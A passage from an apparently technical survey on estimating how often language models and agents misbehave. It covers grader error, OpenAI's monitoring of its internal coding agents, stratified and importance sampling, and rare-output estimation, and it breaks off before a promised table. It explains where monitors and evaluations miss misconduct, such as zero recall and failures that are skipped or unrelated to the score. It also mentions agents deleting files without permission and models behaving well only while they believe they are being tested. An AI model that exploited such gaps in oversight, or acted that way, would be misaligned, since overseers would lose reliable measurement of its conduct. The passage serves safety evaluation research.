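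A grader's accuracy can also vary with the model that wrote the text. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large graded biology answers from two models. Recall plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. The correction divides by this quantity, so a small value magnifies every error. Applying one set of error rates to both models here produced a confident conclusion in the wrong direction. The same mistake is easy to make when comparing an updated model with its predecessor.

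Another estimator, PPI++, performed better in Fiedler's simulations. It starts from the share of true cases in a human-labelled sample of the model's own responses, then adjusts that share using the grader's labels. The estimate is steadier when the grader is poor. But if the behaviour is very rare, the human-labelled sample will usually contain no cases.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

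In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that monitors the coding agents its own staff use. It covers 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and the rest comes mostly from custom or local setups. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that after each session ends, GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews it, including the agent's tool calls and written reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to people.

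Over about five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs and raised roughly 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. If there were 20 million runs, that is one moderate alert in 20,000. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that many of the moderate alerts came from staff deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. Including those alerts would overstate the prevalence of misconduct, while any cases the monitor missed would understate it.

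OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently, along with cases they had not reported. That is reassuring about conspicuous misconduct, but it does not measure recall, because employees report only what they notice. Suppose 100 runs contain misconduct, and it is obvious in 20 of them. If employees report ten of the obvious cases, and the monitor flags all 20 but none of the subtle ones, the monitor has caught every reported case but its recall is 20%. The reports could be used to estimate recall only if employees were as likely to notice the cases the monitor misses as the cases it catches.

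The absence of top-severity alerts has the same limitation. If the monitor caught every such case, 20 million independent runs without an alert would put the 95% upper bound on their rate at about one in 6.7 million. With a recall of 10%, the bound would be about one in 670,000, and with a recall of zero there would be no bound.

A recall of zero can happen in practice. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee chain. In 100 test conversations, an automated check raised no alarms, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, such as mishandled order confirmations. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the grader wrote notes about suspected faults in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with confirmations or the shopping cart, and 113 of those ended up under "brand voice" because the grader's instructions had no suitable category.

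None of this raised an alarm with staff, because the check was triggered only by crashes and a few fixed rules, not by the grader's scores. The prevalence correction can't estimate prevalence in this case, because with no flags, no false alarms and a recall of zero, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Evaluators therefore need to measure the recall of the whole system, from the transcript to the final alert.

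### Validating a grader when true cases are scarce

Researchers often validate graders least thoroughly for the rarest behaviours, because they have few cases to test. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses Claude models to grade real conversations for signs that users are giving up their own judgement. The researchers compared the graders for warning signs with human ratings of 50 conversations, but validated the graders for actual harm less extensively because such cases were rare.

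One solution is to audit a random sample of the transcripts that the grader did not flag. In the 0.025% example, people have confirmed true cases in 0.02% of all transcripts. If they read 3,000 unflagged transcripts and find no true cases, missed cases could still make up as much as 0.1% of all transcripts, five times the share already confirmed. The audit would therefore show only that recall is at least 17%. Showing that recall is at least 80% would require reading about 60,000 unflagged transcripts and finding no missed cases, though a weighted audit that favours suspicious transcripts can need fewer.

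Such audits are more practical for behaviours that are less rare. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) used a small language model to label more than 124,000 discussions between programmers. In an audit of discussions that had not gone to human review, four of the 4,800 labelled non-toxic were toxic. At that rate, 100,000 such discussions would contain about 83 missed cases (95% interval 23 to 213).

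Evaluators can get positives without searching for them by planting known cases, as in the test of discovery methods. If 48 of 50 planted cases trigger an alert, the 95% interval for recall is 86% to 99.5%. This tests the whole system, and it would have exposed the disconnected check in the ordering agent. But planted cases may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the recall estimate may be too high. Dubois and colleagues suggest another way to get positives, by running a deliberately broad scanner and labelling its results by hand. For instance, an evaluator looking for agents that cheat by searching the web could first flag all internet use.

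A second grader can find cases that the first one missed, and the overlap between them can be used to estimate the total. If one grader finds a true cases, another finds b, and c of these are found by both, the estimated total is ab/c, provided their misses are independent. For example, if they find 60 and 50 cases, with 40 in common, the estimated total is 75, of which they have found 70. If both graders overlook subtle cases, however, the true total could be several times higher than the estimate.

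Results from Rahman and colleagues suggest that shared errors are a serious problem even when the graders come from different developers. They gave Ministral and Qwen the same prompt and compared the models' labels with human ones on 898 discussions. The reported error rates imply that Ministral mislabelled 78 discussions and that Qwen made the same error on 74 of them.

A better method was to have Ministral score each discussion for eight features, such as escalating tension and indirect criticism, and to train a small classifier to predict from these scores where Ministral's label was wrong. The classifier flagged 80 discussions for human review, including 54 of the 78 that Ministral had mislabelled. It learned from a collection with 202 toxic discussions, far more positive examples than an evaluator would have for a newly discovered behaviour.

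## Choosing which logs and prompts to examine closely

A grader can label a million transcripts, but people may have time to read only two thousand. Reading the two thousand that look worst finds the most cases, and reading two thousand at random gives the simplest estimate of prevalence. Sampling suspicious logs at a known higher rate can find many of the cases and still allow a reasonable estimate of prevalence.

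### Sampling from groups

In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the logs into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. The evaluator can define the groups using any information available for every log, such as a probe score or a grader's label. For agent runs, Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at runs that hit a token limit, succeed in suspiciously few steps, or solve hard tasks while failing easy ones.

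Let N_h be the number of logs in group h, n_h the number that people read, and k_h the number of cases they find. The estimated total number of cases is

T = Σ N_h k_h / n_h,

and dividing T by the number of logs in all groups gives the prevalence. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, prove that this kind of estimate is right on average for any grouping, as long as every group contributes at least one log. A poor score therefore wastes effort without biasing the result.

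Suppose a score that takes little compute puts 10,000 of a million logs in a high-risk group and the rest in a low-risk group. Reviewers read 1,000 logs from each group and find 20 cases in the high-risk sample and none in the low-risk sample. The estimate is 200 cases in the high-risk group, with a 95% interval of roughly 120 to 310, and zero in the low-risk group. But by the rule of three, the upper bound on the low-risk rate is 3/1,000, so the 990,000 low-risk logs could contain up to about 2,970 cases, nearly 15 times the estimate for the high-risk group.

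Reading the other 9,000 high-risk logs would determine the first number but leave the second unchanged, so an evaluator who reads only flagged logs can't know the total.

### Weighting each log by its chance of selection

The same calculation works log by log. Let π_i be the probability that the sample includes log i, and let y_i be 1 if that log shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator of the total number of logs that show the behaviour is the sum of y_i/π_i over the sampled logs. In the example, π_i is 1/10 for high-risk logs and 1/990 for low-risk ones, so the 20 cases add 200 to the estimate. A single case in the low-risk sample would have added 990.

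This inverse-probability weighting works because a case with a 1-in-990 chance of selection adds 990 to the estimate when it is selected and nothing otherwise, so it adds 1 on average. If some logs have no chance of selection, no weighting can account for the cases in them.

The weights are correct only if reviewers finish the sample. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube measures the share of videos that break its rules. Reviewers may take the highest-scoring videos first, so the ones they never reach are mostly low-scoring. Dividing by the number of items reviewed in each group, instead of the number planned, corrects for this if the missing items in a group are no more likely to be cases than the reviewed ones.

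### How many logs to read from each group

Neyman allocation divides a fixed number of reviews so as to make the estimate as precise as possible. The rule is

n_h ∝ N_h σ_h,

where σ_h is the standard deviation of the outcome within group h. For a yes-or-no behaviour with prevalence p_h in the group, σ_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)), which is close to √p_h when the behaviour is rare. A log that is 100 times as likely to be a case should therefore have about ten times the chance of selection. Liu derives the same square-root rule for YouTube's classifier scores.

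The table compares five ways to allocate 2,000 reviews among the million logs. The assumed prevalence is 2% in the high-risk group and 1 in 100,000 in the rest, so the true total is about 210 cases. The standard error is the typical size of the error in the estimated total.

| Allocation | High-risk logs read | Low-risk logs read | Cases found, on average | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
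| Random | 20 | 1,980 | 0.4 | 324 |
| Neyman | 618 | 1,382 | 12 | 101 |
| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 108 |
| Proportional to expected cases | 1,906 | 94 | 38 | 324 |
| High-risk only | 2,000 | 0 | 40 | no estimate |

Neyman's rule assigns 69% of the reviews to the low-risk group, because that group is 99 times larger. The resulting estimate is as precise as one from a random sample about ten times the size. An equal split is almost as precise and finds more cases, so it suits an evaluator who wants both an estimate and examples. Dividing the reviews in proportion to each group's expected number of cases finds nearly as many cases as reading only high-risk logs, but the estimate is no better than a random sample's, because one case among the 94 low-risk logs reviewed would add about 10,500 to the estimated total.

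Even Neyman's standard error is misleading here, because the 1,382 low-risk logs would contain a case in only about 1.4% of samples. In nearly all the others, the standard error computed from the sample would be about 56 instead of 101. Liu warns that ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow when a group yields few positives, and that sampling such groups less makes this worse. YouTube uses a stratified version of the Wilson interval, which adds small artificial counts to each group.

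### Searching and surveying

*Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) formally defines two goals: finding as many targets as possible (active search) and estimating the number of targets in the whole set with low variance (active surveying).

Reading the most suspicious log next isn't always the best search strategy. In an example adapted from Garnett and colleagues, a reviewer can read two of three logs. Two of the logs are near-duplicates that are either both unsafe or both safe, with a 10% chance of being unsafe. The third is unrelated and has a 15% chance. A reviewer who starts with the unrelated log will find 0.25 unsafe logs on average. Starting with a near-duplicate raises the average to 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.335, because the reviewer can read the other near-duplicate if the first is unsafe and the unrelated log if it is safe. In a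 survey, reading the second near-duplicate would be wasted effort because its label is already known.

### Active testing

Unlike stratification, which treats all the logs in a group alike, active testing gives each item its own selection probability and can revise it after every label. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) introduced the framework for estimating a model's average loss, a score for how wrong its answers are, from few labelled examples. A second model, the surrogate, predicts the loss on each unlabelled item. The evaluator selects an item with probability proportional to that prediction, obtains the true label, retrains the surrogate if practical, and repeats.

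Without a correction, this would make the tested model look worse than it is, because the sample favours items it gets wrong. With N items in the pool, M labels to spend, and q_m the probability with which the evaluator chose the item selected at step m, the weight for that item's loss is

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1].

The estimate is the average of the weighted losses. Under random selection, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. When M is much smaller than N, an item with half that chance of being selected has a weight of almost 2. On image classifiers, Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for simpler datasets and about half as many for a harder one.

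For yes-or-no outcomes, selecting in proportion to the predicted loss is no more precise than random sampling if the surrogate's probabilities are accurate, as with the proportional row in the table. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) instead selects in proportion to the square root of the average squared loss, which for a yes-or-no behaviour is again the square root of its probability.

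### Extensions to language models

Retraining a surrogate language model after every label takes a lot of compute. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by putting a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and leaving the surrogate fixed after that. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model worked as a surrogate for the 70-billion-parameter version. The method also worked when the larger model answered only the selected items. In the main experiments, on four text-classification tasks, it reduced error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling.

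The main failure came from bad labels. Active testing of the 70-billion-parameter model with a surrogate of the same size did poorly on a set of film-review sentences. Of the 45 items on which the tested model had the highest loss, 75% had wrong labels. Removing high-loss items fixed the problem. Wrong labels could do similar damage in a search for rare behaviours, because a false alarm on a log with a low selection probability gets a large weight.

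Berrada and colleagues also estimate the error of a single run by repeatedly resampling its weighted losses. Their approximate 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time. But like Miller's standard errors, this estimate is zero when the sample contains no cases.

Liu and colleagues found that the weights caused problems when models wrote out full answers. If a question is easy for the surrogate but the tested model fails it, that question has a low selection probability and a large weight, so it can dominate the estimate. Two adapted versions of active testing did no better than random sampling on any of four benchmarks.

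They returned to stratification. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and the questions are easier to group by how much those answers differ in meaning, a measure called semantic entropy. With five groups, the number of labels for group h is

n_h ∝ N_h (√(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75),

where p_h is the average share of the surrogate's answers that agree with its most common one. The square root is at most 0.5, so no group's sampling rate can be much more than 1.7 times another's, apart from rounding. This cautious version of Neyman's rule needed 22.9% fewer labels on average than random sampling for the same precision. The gain could be much larger for rare behaviours, because risk varies far more between groups, but the experiments measured ordinary wrong answers.

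Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also use a predictor that takes little compute to label the whole pool. They take the difference between each example's predicted loss and the pool's average predicted loss, then subtract a multiple of it from the example's true loss. This leaves the pool average unchanged but removes variation that the predictor explains. With the best multiple, the estimate's variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the original estimate and the correction. They tested the method on tabular and image data.

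The correction would help little when the behaviour is rare and the detector raises many false alarms. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, the labels from a detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate have a correlation of only about 0.09 with the true labels. In a random sample, the correction would then reduce the variance by less than 1%.

### Which prompts deserve more rollouts

Evaluators who can generate new responses must also decide how many rollouts to give each prompt. With n random prompts and r rollouts of each, the variance of the estimated average failure rate is

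[Var(p) + E(p(1 − p))/r] / n,

where p is a prompt's elicitation probability, and Var and E are its variance and average across prompts. For a fixed total of n × r rollouts, this is smallest when r is 1, as the design effect implies. But finding the prompts that sometimes fail requires repeats. A prompt with a 2% elicitation probability has a 90% chance of passing five rollouts and a 95% chance of failing at least once in 150.

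*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tests whether prompts that pass a few rollouts can be ranked by their risk of failing later. Broadwater and Broadwater ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies, on two small models. Each prompt had five rollouts, followed by a separate set of 150 to check the rankings.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
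|---|---:|---:|
| Unsafe responses, 5 rollouts | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 rollouts | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure in 5 rollouts | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure in 150 rollouts | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts that passed all 5 | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of those, failed in the 150 | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

The average rate hardly changed, but the number of prompts known to fail doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma.

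To rank the prompts that had passed, the researchers trained XGBoost, a classifier made of many small decision trees, on the outcomes of the first five rollouts. Its inputs were an embedding of each prompt and 35 text features, such as length and readability. They scored each prompt with a classifier trained without any prompts that shared its intent, so the score could not depend on matching paraphrases. They did not use the results of the 150 rollouts for training.

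They then selected the top 10% of the ranking for follow-up. For Qwen, 201 of the 493 selected prompts failed (40.8%), which is 2.54 times the rate for random selection (95% interval 2.30 to 2.81). For Gemma, 40 of 561 failed, which is 1.87 times the random rate (1.34 to 2.36). The next table compares these gains with the gains from simpler methods.

| Ranking method | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---:|---:|
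| Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Longest prompts first | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| Average similarity to the five nearest failing prompts | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Share of failing prompts among the 20 nearest | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Logistic regression | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| XGBoost, embedding and text | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| XGBoost, all features | 2.50 | 2.06 |

Most of the gain arises because prompts similar to known failures tend to fail too. An evaluator could get nearly the same benefit by following up the nearest neighbours of already failed prompts, without training a classifier.

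The follow-up took about 74,000 rollouts for Qwen, compared with about 738,000 to follow up all the prompts that had passed. It still missed three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and four-fifths of Gemma's. A second test, on 313 prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark, gave gains between 1.25 and 4.98, but the largest gain comes from finding one of only two hidden failures.

Grading errors are a more serious problem. The grader, GPT-4o mini, agreed with a human on 80% of 200 responses, and about a fifth of the failures it reported were false. If it wrongly failed just 1 in 3,900 or so safe responses, 3.8% of safe prompts would appear to fail at least once in 150 rollouts, which would account for all of Gemma's figure. The same grader labelled both runs, so the ranking may partly identify prompts it tends to misgrade.

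A fixed depth of 150 is also unlikely to be the most efficient choice. An evaluator who only wants to find failing prompts can stop testing a prompt at its first confirmed failure, or once it has produced enough safe responses. If the elicitation probabilities of similar prompts follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b, a prompt's expected probability after k safe rollouts is a/(a + b + k). With a = 0.2 and b = 9.8, this falls from 2% to 1% after ten safe rollouts and 0.5% after thirty. At that point, it is better to use the next rollout on an untested prompt with an expected probability of 1%.

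### Failures unrelated to the score

All these methods find a behaviour efficiently only if the score is related to it. Suppose the score in the million-log example comes from a deception probe, and the logs also contain 100 cases of agents deleting files without permission, unrelated to deception. Reading all 10,000 high-risk logs would uncover about one of these cases, and a random sample of 1,000 low-risk logs would have only a 9.5% chance of including any of the other 99.

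Scores fitted to past results can make such a gap permanent. Liu describes how a group of low-scoring videos with no past positives can get an estimated violation rate of zero. The sampling rule then selects nothing from that group, so no later sample can correct the estimate. People who upload forbidden videos may also learn to make videos that the classifier scores as safe.

The usual protection is to draw a share λ of the sample at random and the rest according to the score. No item's weight can then exceed 1/λ times its weight in a purely random sample. Liu suggests a λ between 0.1 and 0.5, and Kossen and colleagues similarly give every item a minimum selection probability. This keeps the estimate from depending on a few very large weights, but it rarely finds behaviour that the score misses. If 500 of 2,000 reviews are reserved for random logs, those 500 have only a 0.5% chance of including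 a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 100,000 logs.

A different score may help more. Kossen and colleagues chose test items using an image classifier's own uncertainty, which was very low for some of its mistakes. On one dataset, the resulting estimates were worse than those from random sampling. A random forest, a simpler kind of model, worked much better as the surrogate there because its errors differed from the classifier's. An evaluator could likewise use several unrelated signals to form the high-risk group, such as a probe, a grader and a record of which files an agent changed. The group would then have a good chance of including the file deletions.

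## Importance sampling of rare outputs

The weighting that corrects a biased sample of logs can also correct a biased sample of responses. If a model fails on a prompt once in a million rollouts, an evaluator would need about a million rollouts to see one failure. With importance sampling, the evaluator instead generates responses with an altered model that fails often, then weights each failure by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the altered model's. This estimates how often a known behaviour occurs, so the evaluator needs a grader for that behaviour before starting.

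### The weighted average

Let p(y) now stand for the probability that the target model writes response y to a given prompt, and let f(y) be 1 if y is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The prompt's elicitation probability is μ = Σ p(y) f(y), where the sum covers every possible response. The altered model, called the proposal, writes y with probability q(y). The evaluator draws N responses from the proposal and computes

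estimate = (1/N) Σ f(y) p(y)/q(y).

The expected value of each term is

Σ q(y) × f(y) p(y)/q(y) = Σ p(y) f(y) = μ.

The q(y) cancels, so the estimate is right on average, provided the proposal can produce every failure that the target model can. If it can't produce some of them, the estimate is too low on average by exactly their total probability.

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request in 10 of every 100,000 responses. It complies at once in two of the ten and refuses before complying in the other eight. The table gives two possible proposals and the weight p/q of a failure under each.

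| Response | Target model | Balanced proposal | Weight | Lopsided proposal | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Complies at once | 2 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.0002 | 50% | 0.00004 |
| Refuses, then complies | 8 in 100,000 | 40% | 0.0002 | 1 in a million | 80 |
| Harmless | the rest | 50% | – | the rest | – |

With the balanced proposal, about 50 of 100 responses are failures, each with a weight of 0.0002. The estimate is 50 × 0.0002/100, or 10 in 100,000, which matches the true rate. Its standard error is 10% of its value. Ordinary sampling would need about a million responses to be as precise.

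### A missed type of failure

The lopsided proposal also fails half the time, but it almost never produces late compliance, the more common type of failure. A sample of 1,000 responses would contain about 500 cases of immediate compliance and, with 99.9% probability, no cases of late compliance. The estimate would then be 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true rate, with an apparent standard error of only 3%.

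The method is still unbiased because rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates. About one sample in 1,000 contains a case of late compliance, whose weight of 80 raises the estimate to about 8%, or 800 times the true value. But an evaluator who runs the procedure once will almost certainly get an underestimate that looks precise.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts that show what a good proposal needs. If r is the share of the proposal's responses that fail, the variance is

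(μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where D is a chi-square divergence, which measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies different failures. It is zero if every failure becomes more likely by the same factor, as with the balanced proposal. For the lopsided one it is about 320,000, and the true standard error of a 1,000-response estimate is about 25 times μ.

The usual warning sign is a low effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each response. If 999 responses have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 1,000, the effective sample size is about four. But this calculation uses only the weights in the sample. In the lopsided example, all 500 or so observed failures have the same weight, so their effective sample size is as high as it can be, although the missing failures would have lowered it.

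Language models usually give every possible text at least a tiny probability, so the formal condition for an unbiased estimate nearly always holds, but it offers little practical protection. Drawing a tenth of the responses from the target model would cap every weight at 10, just as including some random logs does in a weighted sample of logs. In a sample of 1,000, a single case of late compliance would then raise the estimate to about 0.9% instead of 8%, but even 0.9% is about 90 times the true value. The 100 responses from the target model would have only a 0.8% chance of including such a case, so the estimate would still usually be too low.

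A better check uses failures the evaluator already has from another source, such as deployment logs. Computing the weight p/q for a known failure takes one pass through each model and no new sampling. A single known case of late compliance would have revealed a weight two million times that of the other failures. The check can't find types of failure that nobody has seen.

### How weights collapse on long texts

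A model writes a response one token at a time, so the weight of a whole response is a product of one ratio per token:

p(y)/q(y) = [p(y₁)/q(y₁)] × [p(y₂ | y₁)/q(y₂ | y₁)] × …

Small differences between the models multiply over the tokens of a response. Suppose the probabilities that the two models assign to each token typically differ by about 10%, in either direction and independently across tokens, so that the logarithm of their ratio has a standard deviation of 0.1. After L tokens, the effective sample size is about e^(−L/100) times the actual one. For 10,000 responses, it is about 3,700 if each has 100 tokens, 67 if each has 500, and less than one if each has 1,000.

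When weights collapse in this way, one or two responses determine the estimate. The proposal can be very different from the target model overall without causing this, as long as it preserves the relative probabilities of the failures. That gets harder as responses get longer, and the experiments below all used responses far shorter than a 100,000-token agent run.

### Rare tokens in small transformers

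The first systematic test on language models involved much simpler events. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and always took the most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the input.

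Wu and Hilton used eight kinds of random input, including hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, and English and Spanish words. They sampled each token in an input independently. For each model and kind of input, they chose 256 target tokens with output probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 model runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of the target tokens even once.

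The reference probabilities come from about 4.3 billion samples. The rarest tokens occur only about four times in those samples, so their reference values are rough.

Both importance-sampling methods favour inputs that make the model more likely to output the target token. A transformer computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and outputs the token with the highest logit. The first method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, estimates how much each possible input token raises the target's logit on average, then samples the helpful tokens more often. It treats each position separately, so it can't account for tokens that matter only in combination.

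The second method, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling, scores the whole input x. It samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x) e^(M(x)/T),

where p(x) is the input's original probability, M(x) is the target token's logit, and T sets how strongly the method favours high logits. Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so the method takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it proposes changing one token, then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to q over the long run.

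The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which works without finding an input that produces the target. They fit a simple probability distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs, then calculate how often activations drawn from that distribution would produce the target.

- **Quadratic Logit Decomposition** splits the activations before the final layer into two uncorrelated parts and assumes that they are independent. It can then combine the first part from any sample with the second part from any other. With n samples this gives n² artificial ones, so 65,000 real samples become more than four billion. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the target.
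- **Gaussian Logit Difference**, a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. It then calculates the chance that the gap closes.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by the Itakura–Saito loss, R − ln R − 1, where R is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. This heavier penalty for underestimates is sensible for safety work.

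Both importance-sampling methods beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat Gaussian Logit Difference. Gaussian Logit Difference was barely better than giving the same well-chosen number for every token. Of the two importance-sampling methods, the one that treats positions separately worked better on the smaller models. The random walk worked better on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more there. The results also depended on the input. For example, the random walk did well on hexadecimal text, but treating positions separately worked far better on Spanish.

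The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the reported accuracy of their estimates. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other target tokens, partly because the loss is undefined for estimates of zero. An evaluator facing a new behaviour would not have the true probabilities needed to fit such a curve.

### Why ARC still prefers extrapolation

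Despite this ranking, Wu and Hilton remain more interested in activation extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find examples of the failure, which is sometimes infeasible. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a particular string is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate the probability as zero, even though it is easy to get a better estimate by treating the output as random.

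In AI safety, this problem arises when a model behaves well until it sees convincing evidence that it is no longer being tested. If the evaluator can't produce that evidence, no search will trigger the failure. An estimate based on the model's internals might still show that the probability of failure isn't zero.

Their other reason is that activation extrapolation might offer a different way to train against failures that no search has found. A developer could try to make a failure rarer by adjusting the model to lower the failure's estimated probability. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding inputs that cause failures and training on them, which developers already do and call adversarial training.

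These are reasons to do more research, but they aren't evidence that current extrapolation methods work on such cases. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* also acknowledges that more advanced sampling methods might have done better than the two Wu and Hilton tried, which would have widened the gap. A single unwanted token is an unrealistic target, because a developer could block it.

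### Harmful responses to a fixed prompt

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, moved from single tokens to whole responses. They estimate the probability that a fixed prompt elicits a harmful response.

They first showed how much a single response can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 responses to each request. For comparison, they generated one response by always choosing the most likely next token.

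| Model | Prompts with a harmful response, one attempt | Prompts with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Even a tiny false-positive rate could explain some of the second column, as with Broadwater and Broadwater's repeated rollouts. But the same grader flagged nothing for 82% of the prompts given to Olmo, so its false-positive rate on Olmo's refusals is probably no more than about one in 50,000, unless the errors are concentrated on a few prompts. Other models may word their refusals in ways that the grader misclassifies more often.

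Angell and colleagues build the proposal by altering the target model's activations to make harmful responses more likely. They bring it closer to the target by blending the two models' token probabilities or by letting the target model finish a response that the altered model started. When the target model finishes the response, the probability ratio for each token after the handover is 1, so only the opening tokens contribute to the weight. They choose the settings on a tenth of the prompts, then use a single proposal for all of them.

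The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary responses but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. With 500 ordinary responses, an evaluator would have only a 5% chance of seeing even one such failure.

They also tested sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, using 20 leading but harmless prompts for each trait on two models. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. It helped more with sycophancy, the rarer trait.

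This is good evidence for probabilities of about one in 10,000 or more, but it can't validate much smaller ones. A prompt that fails once in 10,000 tries produces about one failure in the reference sample, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5 in a million to 5 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also left out of the comparison any prompt with no failures in the reference sample, which is where importance sampling would be most useful. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which nobody could check by ordinary sampling. A proposal distribution that misses the main type of failure would also produce very low estimates.

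Grading errors can also distort the estimate more here than in an ordinary sample. The proposal produces typical refusals less often than the target model does, so they have weights above 1. If the grader mistakes one refusal with a weight of 2 for a harmful response, the error adds 0.002 to an estimate based on 1,000 samples. That is 20 times a true rate of one in 10,000, so a person should read the responses graded harmful that have the largest weights.

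An accurate estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had Grok 3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. A question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated 0.02% chance of a harmful answer from Qwen, but the worst paraphrase had a 45% chance. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful answers much sooner. An evaluator interested in deployment therefore needs estimates for many prompts, which is easier when each one takes less computation. Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to extrapolate to the highest chance of a harmful answer in a larger set of unseen prompts.

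The method needs access to the model's weights, and the experiments cover only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend the method to reasoning models and conversations, but the importance weight would include a ratio for every reasoning token, or for every token the model writes across a conversation, so it would probably collapse much sooner.

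### Learning a proposal that covers more failures

Yang and colleagues aim at much rarer events, down to one in a billion, where the evaluator may have no examples to build a proposal from. Their method, iterative unalignment, gradually changes the target model's weights to make the event more common, while penalising moves too far from the original model's probabilities at each token. They strengthen the penalty when the effective sample size is too low and weaken it when it is high.

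The penalty matters because training can make the proposal lopsided without any visible sign. Each update uses responses sampled from the current proposal. If an update makes one type of failure more common at the expense of another, the neglected type appears less often in the next batch, so its large weights are rarely observed. When the penalty was too weak, the proposal became concentrated on a few easy routes to the event, and the estimated probability was far too low. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights seen in training "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

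Training also needs a signal that shows whether the proposal is getting closer to an event it has not yet produced. The signal doesn't have to match the event exactly. If it also favours some harmless responses, samples are wasted, because the grader scores those responses zero. Leaving out some failures is worse, because training then won't steer the proposal towards them and no penalty can restore them. In a small test by Yang and colleagues, a proposal trained to produce one word became less accurate when alternative words or further required words were added to the event.

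Most of the 319 test events were simple, such as whether a particular token appears anywhere in the next 10 to 50 tokens. This made the true probabilities measurable. For any ordinary response, the model's own output gives the probability of the target token v at each position, so Yang and colleagues could compute

Σ P(v | text so far),

where the sum covers every position up to and including the one where v first appears, or all positions if it never does. The average of this sum over many responses equals the probability that v appears at all, and every response contributes to it even if v never occurs. With about a million responses, they measured a probability of 4 in a billion to within about 1%. Counting occurrences would take around 100 billion responses to measure a one-in-a-billion probability to within 10%. No such shortcut exists for a behaviour like deception.

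The next table compares the number of samples needed for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth. All results are for 10-token texts from GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters. The last column also accounts for training the proposal.

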